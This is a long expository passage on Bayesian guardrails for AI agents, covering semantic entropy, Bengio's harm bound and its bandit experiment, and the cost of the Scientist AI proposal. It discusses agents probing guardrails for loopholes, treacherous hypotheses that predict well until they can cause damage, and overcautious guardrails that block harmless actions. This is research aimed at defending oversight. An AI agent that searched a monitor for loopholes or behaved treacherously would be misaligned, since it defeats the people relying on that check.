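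Some adapter methods have convergence proofs. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Sahin, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) proves that its samplers approach the target distribution, even when small batches of data occasionally produce extremely large errors. But the proof measures closeness by Fisher information, which compares the slopes of the two distributions. If a sampler gets the shape of the distribution right within each group of hypotheses but gets the odds between well-separated groups wrong, the slopes still match almost everywhere. The theorem could therefore hold even if the sampler put the odds of harmless to harmful at 300 to one when the correct odds were three to one.

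### Missing uncertainty between familiar cases

The assumed shape can also make a model confident where it has no data. If a network has seen two well-separated clusters of examples, its predictions should be less certain in the gap between them. Foong, Burt and colleagues proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) that some common approximations cannot represent this added uncertainty in a network with one hidden layer.

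Their theorem for independent bell curves concerns two points p and q on a line through the origin, and a third point r that lies between them and is closer to the origin than either. The variance of the network's output f, a measure of its uncertainty, must satisfy

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

If the variance is 0.01 at each cluster, it cannot exceed 0.02 at r, however wide the gap. Dropout that leaves the inputs switched on has a tighter limit, since the variance anywhere between two points cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those points.

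These limits arise because the approximations treat the weights leading to the output as independent. With the first layer held fixed, the output's variance is a sum of terms, one for each hidden unit. Each term is zero on one side of a boundary and grows quadratically on the other, so their sum can't peak in the gap between groups of data. Correlated weights could produce such a peak, because their variations can cancel near the data without cancelling in the gap. A better prior or more training can't remove the limits, since they come from the family of distributions.

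Foong and colleagues checked that the approximation, not the network, was at fault. On a small problem with two clusters of data, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave much higher uncertainty in the gap between them, while the variational and dropout methods were as confident there as at the data. They also proved that with two hidden layers, both approximations can represent almost any pattern of uncertainty. In practice, training did not find the right pattern, and deeper networks were still often about ten times too confident in the gap. Even when the researchers started from a solution with the correct uncertainty, the network lost that uncertainty during further training.

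The practical effect can be large. In a test on ship propulsion data, each method chose 50 examples to label, always taking the one it was most uncertain about. With exact inference in an infinitely wide network, the prediction error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 when examples were chosen at random. With a variational network with one hidden layer, the error was 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random choices. The variational network missed entire clusters of data that lay between others.

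Researchers disagree somewhat about how serious the problem is in deep networks. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) argues that independent bell curves become much more expressive as layers are added. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) shows a three-layer network with substantial uncertainty in the gap, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives. That experiment selected from a range of temperatures, whereas Foong's group used the ordinary posterior.

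The one-layer theorems don't apply to a language model with dozens of layers. But BLoB makes the same independence assumption, and the experiments with deeper networks suggest that a method can fail to learn the right uncertainty even when it is flexible enough to represent it. A guardrail's training data might include a script running safely on test servers and other scripts running safely on live ones. Running the first script on a live server falls between those cases, where false confidence would be most harmful.

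### Semantic entropy

Developers can also estimate uncertainty without any posterior over weights, by asking the model the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this to find confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. Simply counting different answers would not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Their method has three steps:

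1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each logically implies the other, as judged by a second language model.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the probability.

In a simplified version, p is the fraction of answers in the group. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is zero. If they split six, three and one, it is 0.90, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A high value suggests the model is guessing.

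Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.790 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, scored 0.691. The results were similar for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy also did better than a classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers, especially when the questions differed from the classifier's training data.

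Generating ten extra answers adds about 1,000% to the compute, before counting the comparisons. If all ten answers differ, checking every pair in both directions takes 90 judgements by the second model. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of the entropy to get the same performance with 41% fewer answers on average. That would bring ten answers down to about six, which is still a lot for a product with many users.

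The more basic limitation is that semantic entropy measures only how consistent one model's answers are. A model that has learned a falsehood will repeat it in all ten samples, giving a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address systematic errors, including those that arise when training rewards dangerous behaviour. In the script example, a model that had settled on the harmless hypothesis would approve the script every time, whatever the posterior probability of the alternative. The method is a useful heuristic for catching guesses, but it does not bound the probability of harm.

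### Predicting the entropy from one pass

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, removed nearly all of the inference overhead. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's hidden state, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. To train the probe, they sampled ten answers to each of many questions, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. The probe learned to predict this label from the hidden state during a single answer. It can also predict the label before the model starts to answer, so a system could decline a question without generating anything.

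As in amortised inference, most of the compute moves into training. The training needs no correct answers, because the labels come from how consistent the model's own answers are. On unfamiliar tasks, the probes detected wrong answers better than probes trained directly on correctness, by 2 to 11 points on a 100-point version of the same score. But they did not match full semantic entropy. Unlike sampling, they also depend on the questions used to train them, and at best they reproduce semantic entropy, which misses errors the model makes consistently.

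These studies come mainly from universities and the research institute SRI International, and most experiments use open models such as Llama and Qwen. They show what the methods can do in research settings, but not whether any leading lab uses them in a released model. A company could run a probe or an adapter ensemble internally without announcing it. Customers can use the simplified form of semantic entropy themselves, because it needs only the model's answers, but they pay for the extra samples.

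## A Bayesian bound on harm, and what approximation does to it

None of these methods for language models puts an upper limit on the probability that an action will do harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) proves such a limit for an idealised guardrail with an exact posterior. The guardrail follows Bengio's cautious rule and blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about how the world produces the data gives that action too high a probability of harm.

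Bengio's group compares the theories to a committee of equally wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which one. A vote may overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of the risk can't be lower than the right member's. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail also needs a way to ignore far-fetched theories without discarding the true one.

### Why the true theory stays plausible

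The argument uses these symbols:

- T is a theory from a countable set, which means that all the theories fit into one numbered list, even if the list is endless. T* is the true theory, which generates the data.
- P(T) and P(T | D) are a theory's prior and its posterior given the data D so far.
- x is the current situation together with the action the agent proposes.
- δ (delta) is the probability of failure that the developer accepts for the guarantee as a whole.
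- α (alpha) sets how implausible a theory must be before the guardrail ignores it.
- C is the highest probability of harm at which the guardrail lets an action through.

The proof follows the quantity W = 1 / P(T* | D), which is large when the true theory looks implausible. A lemma shows that W is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never higher than its current one. When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies W by m(z) / P*(z). Here P*(z) is the probability of z under the true theory, and m(z) is its average probability under all the theories, weighted by the posterior. Since the true theory generates the data, each z occurs with probability P*(z), and the expected multiplier is

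Σ P*(z) × m(z) / P*(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1

Misleading observations occur, but too rarely to raise W on average. Suppose a coin is fair, the only rival theory predicts heads 90% of the time, and each theory has a prior of 0.5. W starts at 2. Heads raises it to 2.8 and tails lowers it to 1.2, so the average is still 2.

Ville's inequality (1939) then limits the chance that W grows large. If a non-negative quantity doesn't rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. The paper compares W to a share price. If a share that earns nothing on average had more than a one-in-twenty chance of reaching twenty times its purchase price, an investor could expect to profit by buying it and waiting to sell at that price.

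W starts at 1 / P(T*), so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. In terms of the posterior, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(T* | D) ≥ δ × P(T*) at every time.

With δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the true theory's posterior never falls below a twentieth of its prior, however long the agent runs. The bound does not require observations to be independent or their distribution to stay the same, which matters because an agent's actions change what it observes next.

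### Two bounds on harm

The paper's weak bound follows almost immediately. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every proposed action,

P(harm | x, T*, D) ≤ max over T of [P(T | D) × P(harm | x, T, D)] / (δ × P(T*))

The bound follows from multiplying and dividing the true probability of harm by P(T* | D). The numerator is then the true theory's posterior times its harm probability, which can't exceed the largest such product. The denominator is at least δ × P(T*).

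The stronger bound leaves out implausible theories altogether. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a running total of their posteriors. It retains each theory whose posterior is at least α times the running total, counting that theory. The retained theories form a set S, which is finite even if the full list is endless. If α < δ × P(T*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

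P(harm | x, T*, D) ≤ max over T in S of P(harm | x, T, D)

The condition on α keeps the true theory in S, because that theory's posterior stays at or above δ × P(T*), which is more than α, and the running total never exceeds 1. The highest harm probability in S is therefore at least as high as the true one. The guardrail blocks the action if that highest value exceeds C.

A simpler version assumes independent observations from an unchanging distribution, so the posterior eventually concentrates on the true theory. The guardrail can then use the single theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. However, this works only after a number of observations that the theorem does not specify, and the paper calls the independence assumption unrealistic.

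Even the stronger bound is hard for a developer to apply, because choosing α requires a lower limit on the prior of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory that is. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) introduced this way of selecting theories in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, for an AI system that imitates a human. They acknowledge that developers would have to estimate the prior, and suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude below it.

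The limit C also applies to one action at a time. An agent that takes a million actions, each with a one-in-a-million risk, has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

The data may also record harm incorrectly. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs and another describes when the records show harm. Both fit equally well while the records are accurate, so more data will not favour the first theory. If the records become inaccurate, the second will fit better. The stronger bound offers partial protection because, with a small enough α, S very probably contains both theories until the first recording error. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

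### The exploding bandit

Bengio's group tested the guardrails in a simulation small enough for exact calculation. It was a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, with unknown rewards. There were 10 arms, each with features drawn at random from a set of 10. A hidden list determined which features counted toward the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that counted, and each reward included random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

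Each of the 10 features either yields reward or doesn't, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 theories. The agent started by giving every theory equal probability, updated after every reward and tended to choose arms with higher expected rewards. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the high rewards the agent sought were also the source of danger, much as profit can conflict with safety. An episode also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejected every arm.

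The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with several values of C:

- The cheating guardrail used the harm probability under the true theory, which a real system would not know.
- The posterior predictive guardrail used the Bayesian model average.
- The independent-data guardrail used the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, although the observations here were not independent.
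- The α guardrail used the most alarming theory in S.

When the limit C was small enough, the cheating guardrail had almost no deaths and the posterior predictive guardrail had none. At C = 0.1, even the cheating guardrail often let the agent die, since an agent that took a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would die in 93% of episodes. The posterior predictive guardrail also allowed frequent deaths at higher limits, and it generally earned less reward than the cheating one.

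The α guardrail's results depended heavily on α. With α near 1, it considered few theories besides the most probable one, rarely rejected an arm and allowed many deaths. Taking these risks increased the agent's reward until early deaths began to reduce it. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so both deaths and rewards were low, even at higher values of C. The independent-data guardrail was similarly cautious. With intermediate α, the results resembled those of the posterior predictive guardrail, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward, sometimes the reverse.

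These results give a developer little practical reason to prefer the α guardrail to a plain average. The agent could do very little in the range where the theorem applies, and the α guardrail had no consistent advantage outside that range.

A separate test measured how often the α guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, mainly because the guardrail overestimated the risk of safer actions. When an action had a true 50% chance of causing harm, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that risk. A developer who raised α because the overall success rate was high would weaken protection against the most dangerous actions.

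### The guarantee in numbers

With equal priors, the true theory has a prior probability of 1/1,024. For a 95% guarantee, δ is 0.05, so α must be less than 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The weak bound's multiplier, 1 / (δ × P(T*)), is 20,480.

That multiplier makes the weak bound almost useless here. The threshold for an explosion was the expected reward of the best arm, about 4.1. Because of the noise, even an arm with an average reward of zero has a 0.002% chance of exceeding it. Once the agent is certain of the true theory, the weak bound puts that chance at 40%. A guardrail with a 10% limit would then reject every arm, including the safest possible.

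The stronger bound has no multiplier, but it is very cautious at the start. Every theory begins with a posterior of 1/1,024, well above the permitted α, so S contains all of them, including the most alarming one, that every feature pays. Under that theory, an arm with five features has an 81% chance of exploding, even if only two of its features really pay and the true chance is under 2%. With a 10% limit, the guardrail would reject any arm with more than two features. All ten arms have more than two in about 57% of episodes, so it would reject every arm at the first step of those episodes.

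The agent then needs enough evidence to remove false theories from S. If a false theory is wrong about one feature, each pull of an arm with that feature lowers the theory's odds relative to the true theory by an average factor of about 1.65. Getting from even odds to one in 20,480 takes about 20 such pulls. Each feature appears in only half the arms, so an agent choosing arms at random would need about 40 pulls, but an episode ends after 25. This helps explain why a small α made the guardrail reject almost every action.

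Each additional feature doubles the number of theories, halves the permitted α and doubles the weak bound's multiplier:

| Features | Theories | α must be less than | Weak bound's multiplier | Posterior samples for a 95% chance of finding a theory at the α cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.00005 | 20,480 | 61,000 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 0.00000005 | 21 million | 63 million |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 0.00000000005 | 21 billion | 64 billion |

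Computation is a greater obstacle than evidence, because an exact update covers every theory and the work doubles with each added feature. The evidence needed to rule out a false theory grows much more slowly. With 20 features, it takes about 34 informative pulls instead of 20.

Sampling from the posterior does not avoid this, because the guardrail has to find theories with posteriors as low as α, and these seldom appear in a sample. With equal priors, the last column is always about 60 times the number of theories, so checking every theory would take less work. An ensemble of ten models is far too small, and so are the 720 samples from the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiment.

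### How an approximation loses the guarantee

Suppose an AI agent runs a battery storage site and proposes charging the batteries faster during a heatwave. A few warm days without trouble have made the third of three theories less likely but haven't ruled it out.

| Theory | Prior | Exact posterior | Approximate posterior | Chance of fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast charging is safe | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.001 |
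| Fast charging wears the batteries out sooner but causes no extra fires | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| A flaw makes the batteries overheat in extreme heat | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.6 |

Assume that the third theory is true and the developer wants a 95% guarantee. This requires α < 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the developer sets α to 0.004. With the exact posterior, all three theories are in S. The most alarming one gives a 60% chance of fire, so a guardrail with a 5% limit blocks the action. The cautious rule is worth having here because the Bayesian model average is only about 1.9%, and a guardrail that used the average would have approved the action.

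An approximate posterior might miss the third theory. S then contains only the first two theories, so the highest estimated chance of fire is 0.1%, and the guardrail approves an action with a 60% chance of starting a fire. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply here because it concerns the exact posterior. As in the maintenance-script example, the omission produces only a small KL divergence, here 0.03.

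Less drastic approximations can fail in the same way. A set of ten samples from the exact posterior would omit the third theory 74% of the time. Tempering the posterior at a temperature of 0.5 would reduce the third theory's probability from 3% to 0.1%, which is below α, so the guardrail would exclude it.

An approximation could keep the guarantee if it never understated any theory's posterior by more than a known factor. For example, if each approximate probability were at least half the exact one, the developer could halve α and the proof would still hold. The guardrail would be more cautious and have more theories to check. But a small average error or KL divergence does not establish such a lower bound, and the approximations for language models don't provide one.

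### Open problems

A co-author who posted *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* on LessWrong agreed that the hard part is obtaining the Bayesian oracle, a system that supplies the posterior and the harm probabilities. The post describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs", not a formal proof of safety.

The paper cites work on networks that infer causal diagrams and on difficult posteriors in language models as evidence that amortised inference can supply the posterior. Those results concern whether a network can produce useful posterior samples, and don't show that it would reliably include a true theory with a posterior probability of 0.00005.

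For each action the agent proposes, the guardrail must also find the plausible theory that predicts the most harm. The paper says that approximating S is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. It suggests training a network to search for such theories by sampling at a low temperature, which favours the highest-scoring candidates. If the score includes predicted harm, this search could find dangerous theories that ordinary sampling would miss. But it would add to inference compute as well as training compute, because it must be repeated for every action the agent considers.

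Participants in a discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about the earlier imitation system, disagreed about how large that overhead could become. They were concerned about treacherous hypotheses, which predict well until a false prediction can do serious damage. One commenter argued that efficient algorithms are likely to run one hypothesis most of the time. A method that had to run all the serious rivals would multiply inference compute by roughly the ratio of the treacherous hypotheses' total prior to the true one's. The commenter thought there was a significant chance that this ratio was 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more, which is beyond Hebbar's category for unsolved problems.

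One of the system's developers replied that a treacherous hypothesis has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it, so it should be more complicated than the truth and have a lower prior. The commenter answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts. For instance, a short program might generate a detailed model of a person, while a direct description of that person would be very long. Neither side could measure the ratio, so the dispute gives no usable estimate of the cost.

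Approximation errors are more serious when an agent can search for them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* raises the question of how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Suppose a guardrail approves one in every 10,000 harmful actions. If the errors are independent, an agent that tries 10,000 variations of a harmful plan has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. An average error rate measured on ordinary actions would greatly understate this risk.

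Overcaution is a problem even with unlimited computation, because some simple theories may fit any amount of past data and still predict that a harmless action will cause a disaster. A commenter on the imitation system described an extreme case with N hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions. At every decision, at least one false hypothesis that has been right so far disagrees with the true one about which action is catastrophic, so the system has to ask a human every time. The developer thought this unrealistic, because most false hypotheses would soon get ordinary predictions wrong and be ruled out.

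A human mentor could reduce the problem. When plausible models disagree, the imitation system lets the human choose. Cohen and colleagues tested it on a simulated travel agency whose clients leave if their restaurant recommendations don't suit them. The system used about half a million models of the human, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which required a recommendation, it asked for help an average of 487 times. No client left in any of 20 runs. Such a small α was practical here because the system could ask someone instead of giving up, and because each answer helped it rule out models.

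Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proved a related result for an agent that pursues rewards, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent has a high probability of avoiding unprecedented events, and it still does at least as well as its mentor. But the agent is tractable only with a very simple class of models. A mentor is also less useful when an agent acts faster than a person can review, or when the person doesn't know whether an action is safe.

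### Must the true theory be on the list?

All these bounds require realizability, which means that the true theory is in the countable set and has a prior above zero. The most fundamental objection to the method is that this assumption may be false, because even exact computation doesn't help if the set leaves out the true theory.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives an example of a posterior that never settles. A coin is fair, but the only theories with positive prior probability are that it favours heads or that it favours tails by the same amount. Chance runs of heads and tails make the posterior swing infinitely often between near certainty in one wrong theory and near certainty in the other.

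Suppose the first theory predicts 90% heads, the second predicts 90% tails, and tails causes harm. Once there have been five more heads than tails, the odds favour the first theory by 9⁵, or 59,049 to one. A guardrail with α set to 0.00005 then ignores the second theory and estimates the risk at 10%, when the true risk is 50%.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that realizability is extremely unrealistic for an agent in the real world. An agent can't fully represent an environment more complex than itself, and its environment includes other agents, the computer it runs on, and any later version of itself. Vanessa Kosoy, whose research agenda the article draws on, says Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity."

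A learner can sometimes make reasonable predictions even when all its theories are wrong. If it assumes a coin has a fixed bias, and the results alternate between heads and tails, it will settle on 50%, which misses the pattern but gets the overall frequency right. If the results come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails), the learner never does well. By the end of a long run, it gives about a two-thirds chance to the side that just came up, which won't appear at all in the next run.

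One reply is to make the list extremely broad. Cohen and colleagues point out that the set of all computer programs is countable, and that a prior can halve with each extra bit of program length, so any theory a program can express has a positive prior. Bengio and colleagues still assume a correct model in their 2026 training proposal. They defend this similarly, by noting that every known scientific model can be written as a program or in words.

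This reply makes realizability much more believable, but it worsens the numerical problem. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, its prior is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and a 95% guarantee would require an α below 10⁻³⁰⁰. A theory of the real world would probably need far more than 1,000 bits, so α would have to be even smaller. With such a small α, the guardrail would need more computation to consider an enormous number of strange theories, and the bandit experiment suggests that it would block nearly everything until it had a great deal of evidence.

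Another reply, that the closest available theory may be good enough, offers limited reassurance about harm. For independent data, the paper says the posterior concentrates on whichever theories have the smallest relative entropy from the truth, a measure of how badly they predict the data on average. But in the coin example, both wrong theories are equally close to the truth, and the posterior keeps shifting between them. A theory can also predict ordinary events very well and be wrong about a rare disaster, because rare events contribute little to an average. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026), an econometrics study, reports that in its setting small changes to the prior can stop the posterior from converging to the closest wrong answer.

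In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution. The agent judges an action by its worst expected result across the set. This lets the agent leave parts of the world unspecified.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with a bet on one of two yes-or-no questions. A right answer pays $1.10 and a wrong one costs $1. An opponent who can predict the agent's answers chooses the question. An ordinary Bayesian agent expects to be right half the time, so it accepts. But it gets both questions right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the opponent can choose one it gets wrong, so it loses an average of 47.5 cents per bet. An infra-Bayesian agent includes this possibility in its set of distributions and declines. Such an agent does not need an exact description of the world,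 but it relies on worst-case reasoning, which also makes the α guardrail so cautious.

Bengio's group suggests using partial theories instead. People often judge a risky decision by imagining a specific way it could go wrong, without explaining everything else. A bound based on such partial explanations might not need a single theory that describes the whole world correctly, and each explanation would take less computation to evaluate. The paper leaves proving such a bound as an open problem.

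## The Scientist AI proposal and its estimated cost

The earlier bound on harm assumes that a developer already has a system that supplies the posterior. Bengio's group has proposed a way to build one, called Scientist AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues describe a network trained so that its answers approach the posterior, and prove a theorem about its safety. Most of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to develop the idea.

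### How the design works

An ordinary language model learns to continue text that people wrote, so it can pick up their errors and biases. Scientist AI's first stage rewrites the training data to separate claims from facts. Most text becomes a record of what a particular source said at a particular time. For example, a web page asserting that the Earth is flat becomes the true statement that its author said so. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements enter the data as facts.

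The second stage trains the predictor, a network that takes a statement y and a context x and gives a probability Q(y | x) that y is true. Training minimises a quantity J, which is zero only when every answer matches the posterior. On most questions about people and society, the data contain many claims and few established facts. So whenever the predictor has to explain why someone made a claim, it must also estimate the probability that the claim is true. It can then learn that a group's shared beliefs explain its members' claims that the Earth is flat better than the planet's shape does.

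A trained component called the explainer generates unobserved statements that might account for the data, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. Averaging over every possible explanation is intractable, so the system averages over a few sets of generated statements. This is amortised inference with some sampling added. The average omits any important statement that the explainer never generates.

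Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its future forecasts could do better by making the world easier to predict, so Scientist AI trains on a fixed set of past data. Its developers also must not choose between saved versions of the predictor based on what happened after release. These rules exclude reinforcement learning that rewards a system for bringing about particular outcomes.

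When the system is in use, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without a proposed answer or action. It blocks the answer or action if that would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount α or more. These estimates are averaged over theories, rather than taken from the plausible theory that gives the highest probability of harm, as in the earlier bound.

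In the battery example, suppose ordinary charging carries a 0.1% chance of fire. With the exact posterior, fast charging raises the average chance to 1.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 19 and raises the log-odds by 3.0. A guardrail with α = 1 would block fast charging, while a 5% limit on the average chance would allow it. But if the approximate posterior misses the theory that the batteries overheat, the estimated increase is zero and the guardrail allows fast charging.

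### What the theorem claims

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a limit the developer sets. Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces such a predictor. It sorts all possible predictors into bands with similar values of J, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. Two quantities then matter:

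- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random.
- C is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share of any band.

At every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

The proof is that after training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the average over the bands is too. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a billion. If C is also a trillion, the bound is 1 and gives no protection. The strength of the bound therefore depends on C and R, and according to the paper, nobody can compute either directly in practice.

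The case for a small R is that the harms in question require many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users before a severe harm occurred. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

That figure is only an illustration and assumes independent errors, which the theorem does not. A neural network's errors are unlikely to be independent, because it uses the same weights for every answer. A predictor that wrongly treats encouraging emotional dependence as harmless, for example, could misjudge all 10,000 turns. The share of dangerous predictors might then be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. According to an appendix to the paper, dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors coincide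 with changes that J hardly penalises.

The case for a small C rests on consequence-invariance. Since training never rewards harmful effects, it does not directly favour dangerous predictors, and could favour them only through accidental correlations. This is a reasonable argument against deception that looks deliberate, but it is harder to apply to R, which also covers bands where J is low. A random network is harmless mainly because it is incompetent, but one in a low-J band would have to predict about as well as a trained network. Such networks are too rare for anyone to collect a sample and count the dangerous ones.

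Researchers could test the claim that R is small by searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar values of J. Finding many would refute the claim, but it could still be false if they found none.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem measures harm by the posterior's probabilities, not by real outcomes. If the data contain no evidence of a hazard, a predictor that omits it matches the posterior and counts as safe. Developers must also check or assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep total risk within the limit, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to serious harm.

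The theorem covers only misalignment in the predictor itself, meaning a tendency to steer events towards a goal its developers didn't choose. It leaves out uncoordinated errors caused by too little data or compute, such as the missing battery theory. It therefore doesn't restore the protection that the earlier bound loses when the posterior is approximate. For these errors, Bengio and colleagues recommend wider safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is high, but this helps only if the predictor detects its own uncertainty.

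The paper also excludes misuse, manipulated training data and questions designed to fool the predictor. The last exclusion matters for LawZero's first planned product, a guardrail AI that blocks harmful behaviour by models already in use. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes the safety case as support for this guardrail, but the theorem gives no protection against an untrusted agent that searches the guardrail for loopholes. In the longer term, Bengio proposes training the agent and the guardrail together as one network, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's errors.

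The step that separates claims from facts is also unfinished. The paper states what the step must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. It offers informal arguments, but no proof, that the predictor will interpret "this is true" as intended on subjects where the data contain only claims. It also proposes tests, such as checking whether answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated.

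### What training would cost

In May 2026, before the paper came out, Bengio told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he did not expect the cost of Scientist AI to differ much from that of an ordinary model. It would use the same kinds of network, the same raw data and the same optimisation methods. Only the objective and the data format would change.

Reformatting the data need not take much compute. Engineers would decide which sources count as factual, without reviewing individual statements, and a language model could label the statements. Processing text with a finished model takes roughly a third of the compute needed to train the same model on that text. If a model one-tenth the size of the new one read and rewrote all the data once, this would add about 7% to the compute needed for a single training pass.

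The new objective could add much more compute. An ordinary model learns from every word of a document in one pass, while Scientist AI must also evaluate the explainer's statements. If training evaluated five statements for each claim, and each took as much compute as the claim, the total per claim would be six times as high. The paper gives no compute figures, so Bengio's estimate is best read as a judgement that such additions will stay small or be offset by faster learning.

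A guardrail for an existing agent is an additional model. Wiblin suggested that building one as capable as the agent would double the compute, and Bengio replied, "Yes, that's roughly right." Bengio had said earlier that a guardrail needs less compute because it specialises in predicting harm. If it needed a tenth as much, the overhead would be 10%. But Bengio also warned that an agent could find loopholes in a less capable monitor, which is a reason not to use a weaker guardrail. A lab that already uses a full-size language model as a monitor has accepted the doubling, so replacing that monitor might add little compute.

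Both figures fall within the range where Hebbar expects competition and incentives to decide whether developers pay. What the money buys depends on how the developer trains the system:

| Option | Cost, according to Bengio | What the theory offers |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with under 10 billion weights from scratch | Within reach of academic groups | A test of the method, but not a competitive model |
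| Fine-tune an existing large model | Much less than training from scratch | No guarantee |
| Train a full-size guardrail from scratch | About double the compute of building the agent alone | A bound on the guardrail's own misalignment, if the assumptions hold |
| Train a full-size Scientist AI instead of an ordinary model | Similar to ordinary training, or billions of dollars | The same bound for the predictor, but not for an agent built on it |

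The guarantee doesn't cover fine-tuning an existing language model, because the theorem assumes that training starts from random weights. An existing model has already learned to imitate people, and Bengio fears this includes their drive for self-preservation. Bengio still thinks fine-tuning is worth trying and hopes to show that honesty improves as it continues. He said "it's probably fine" of an early version that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. That version would be a heuristic inspired by the theorem, so a lab paying for it would have to rely on test results instead of a proof.

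### What each answer would cost

The comparison with ordinary training also leaves out the compute needed to answer questions. The predictor has a fast mode, which gives a probability directly, and a slow mode, which samples explanations and averages over them. If the slow mode samples ten explanations of five statements each, the predictor evaluates all 50 statements and then the original question once per explanation, making 60 evaluations instead of one. The guardrail adds two questions, about the risk of answering and the risk of withholding the answer. If these are also answered in the slow mode, the total is 180 evaluations.

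Even without the guardrail, the slow mode has an overhead of 5,900% compared with the fast mode. Using it on a tenth of questions would reduce the average overhead to 590%. The gap with current products is probably smaller, because each evaluation produces only one number and many language models already write long chains of reasoning before they answer. For an agent, though, the guardrail has to run again for every action.

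Ten sets is also a small number for finding rare dangers, as ten posterior samples was in the battery example. Training the explainer to look for hazards could reduce the number needed, but testing would be needed to check whether it found the right ones.

Some questions need further evaluations because the answer affects the outcome. For example, if voters follow the system's election forecast, predicting that either candidate will win could make it happen. The system therefore has to search for a probability that stays accurate after publication. If it finds several, it chooses among them by explicit rules, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm.

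### Whether the method would also improve capability

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that, with the same data and compute, Scientist AI should be more capable than an ordinary model. One reason is that it must break its reasoning into statements whose probabilities are consistent with one another. Another is that learning causes should help it handle distribution shift, because the laws of physics stay the same when circumstances change. If Bengio is right, the alignment tax could be negative, and companies would have a commercial reason to adopt the method.

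The 2026 paper makes the weaker claim that a good enough Scientist AI predictor would retain the information an ordinary language model uses to predict the next word, and could do so with the same data and compute. The paper calls this an engineering requirement and does not test it. Retaining that information would not by itself make the system better at useful work.

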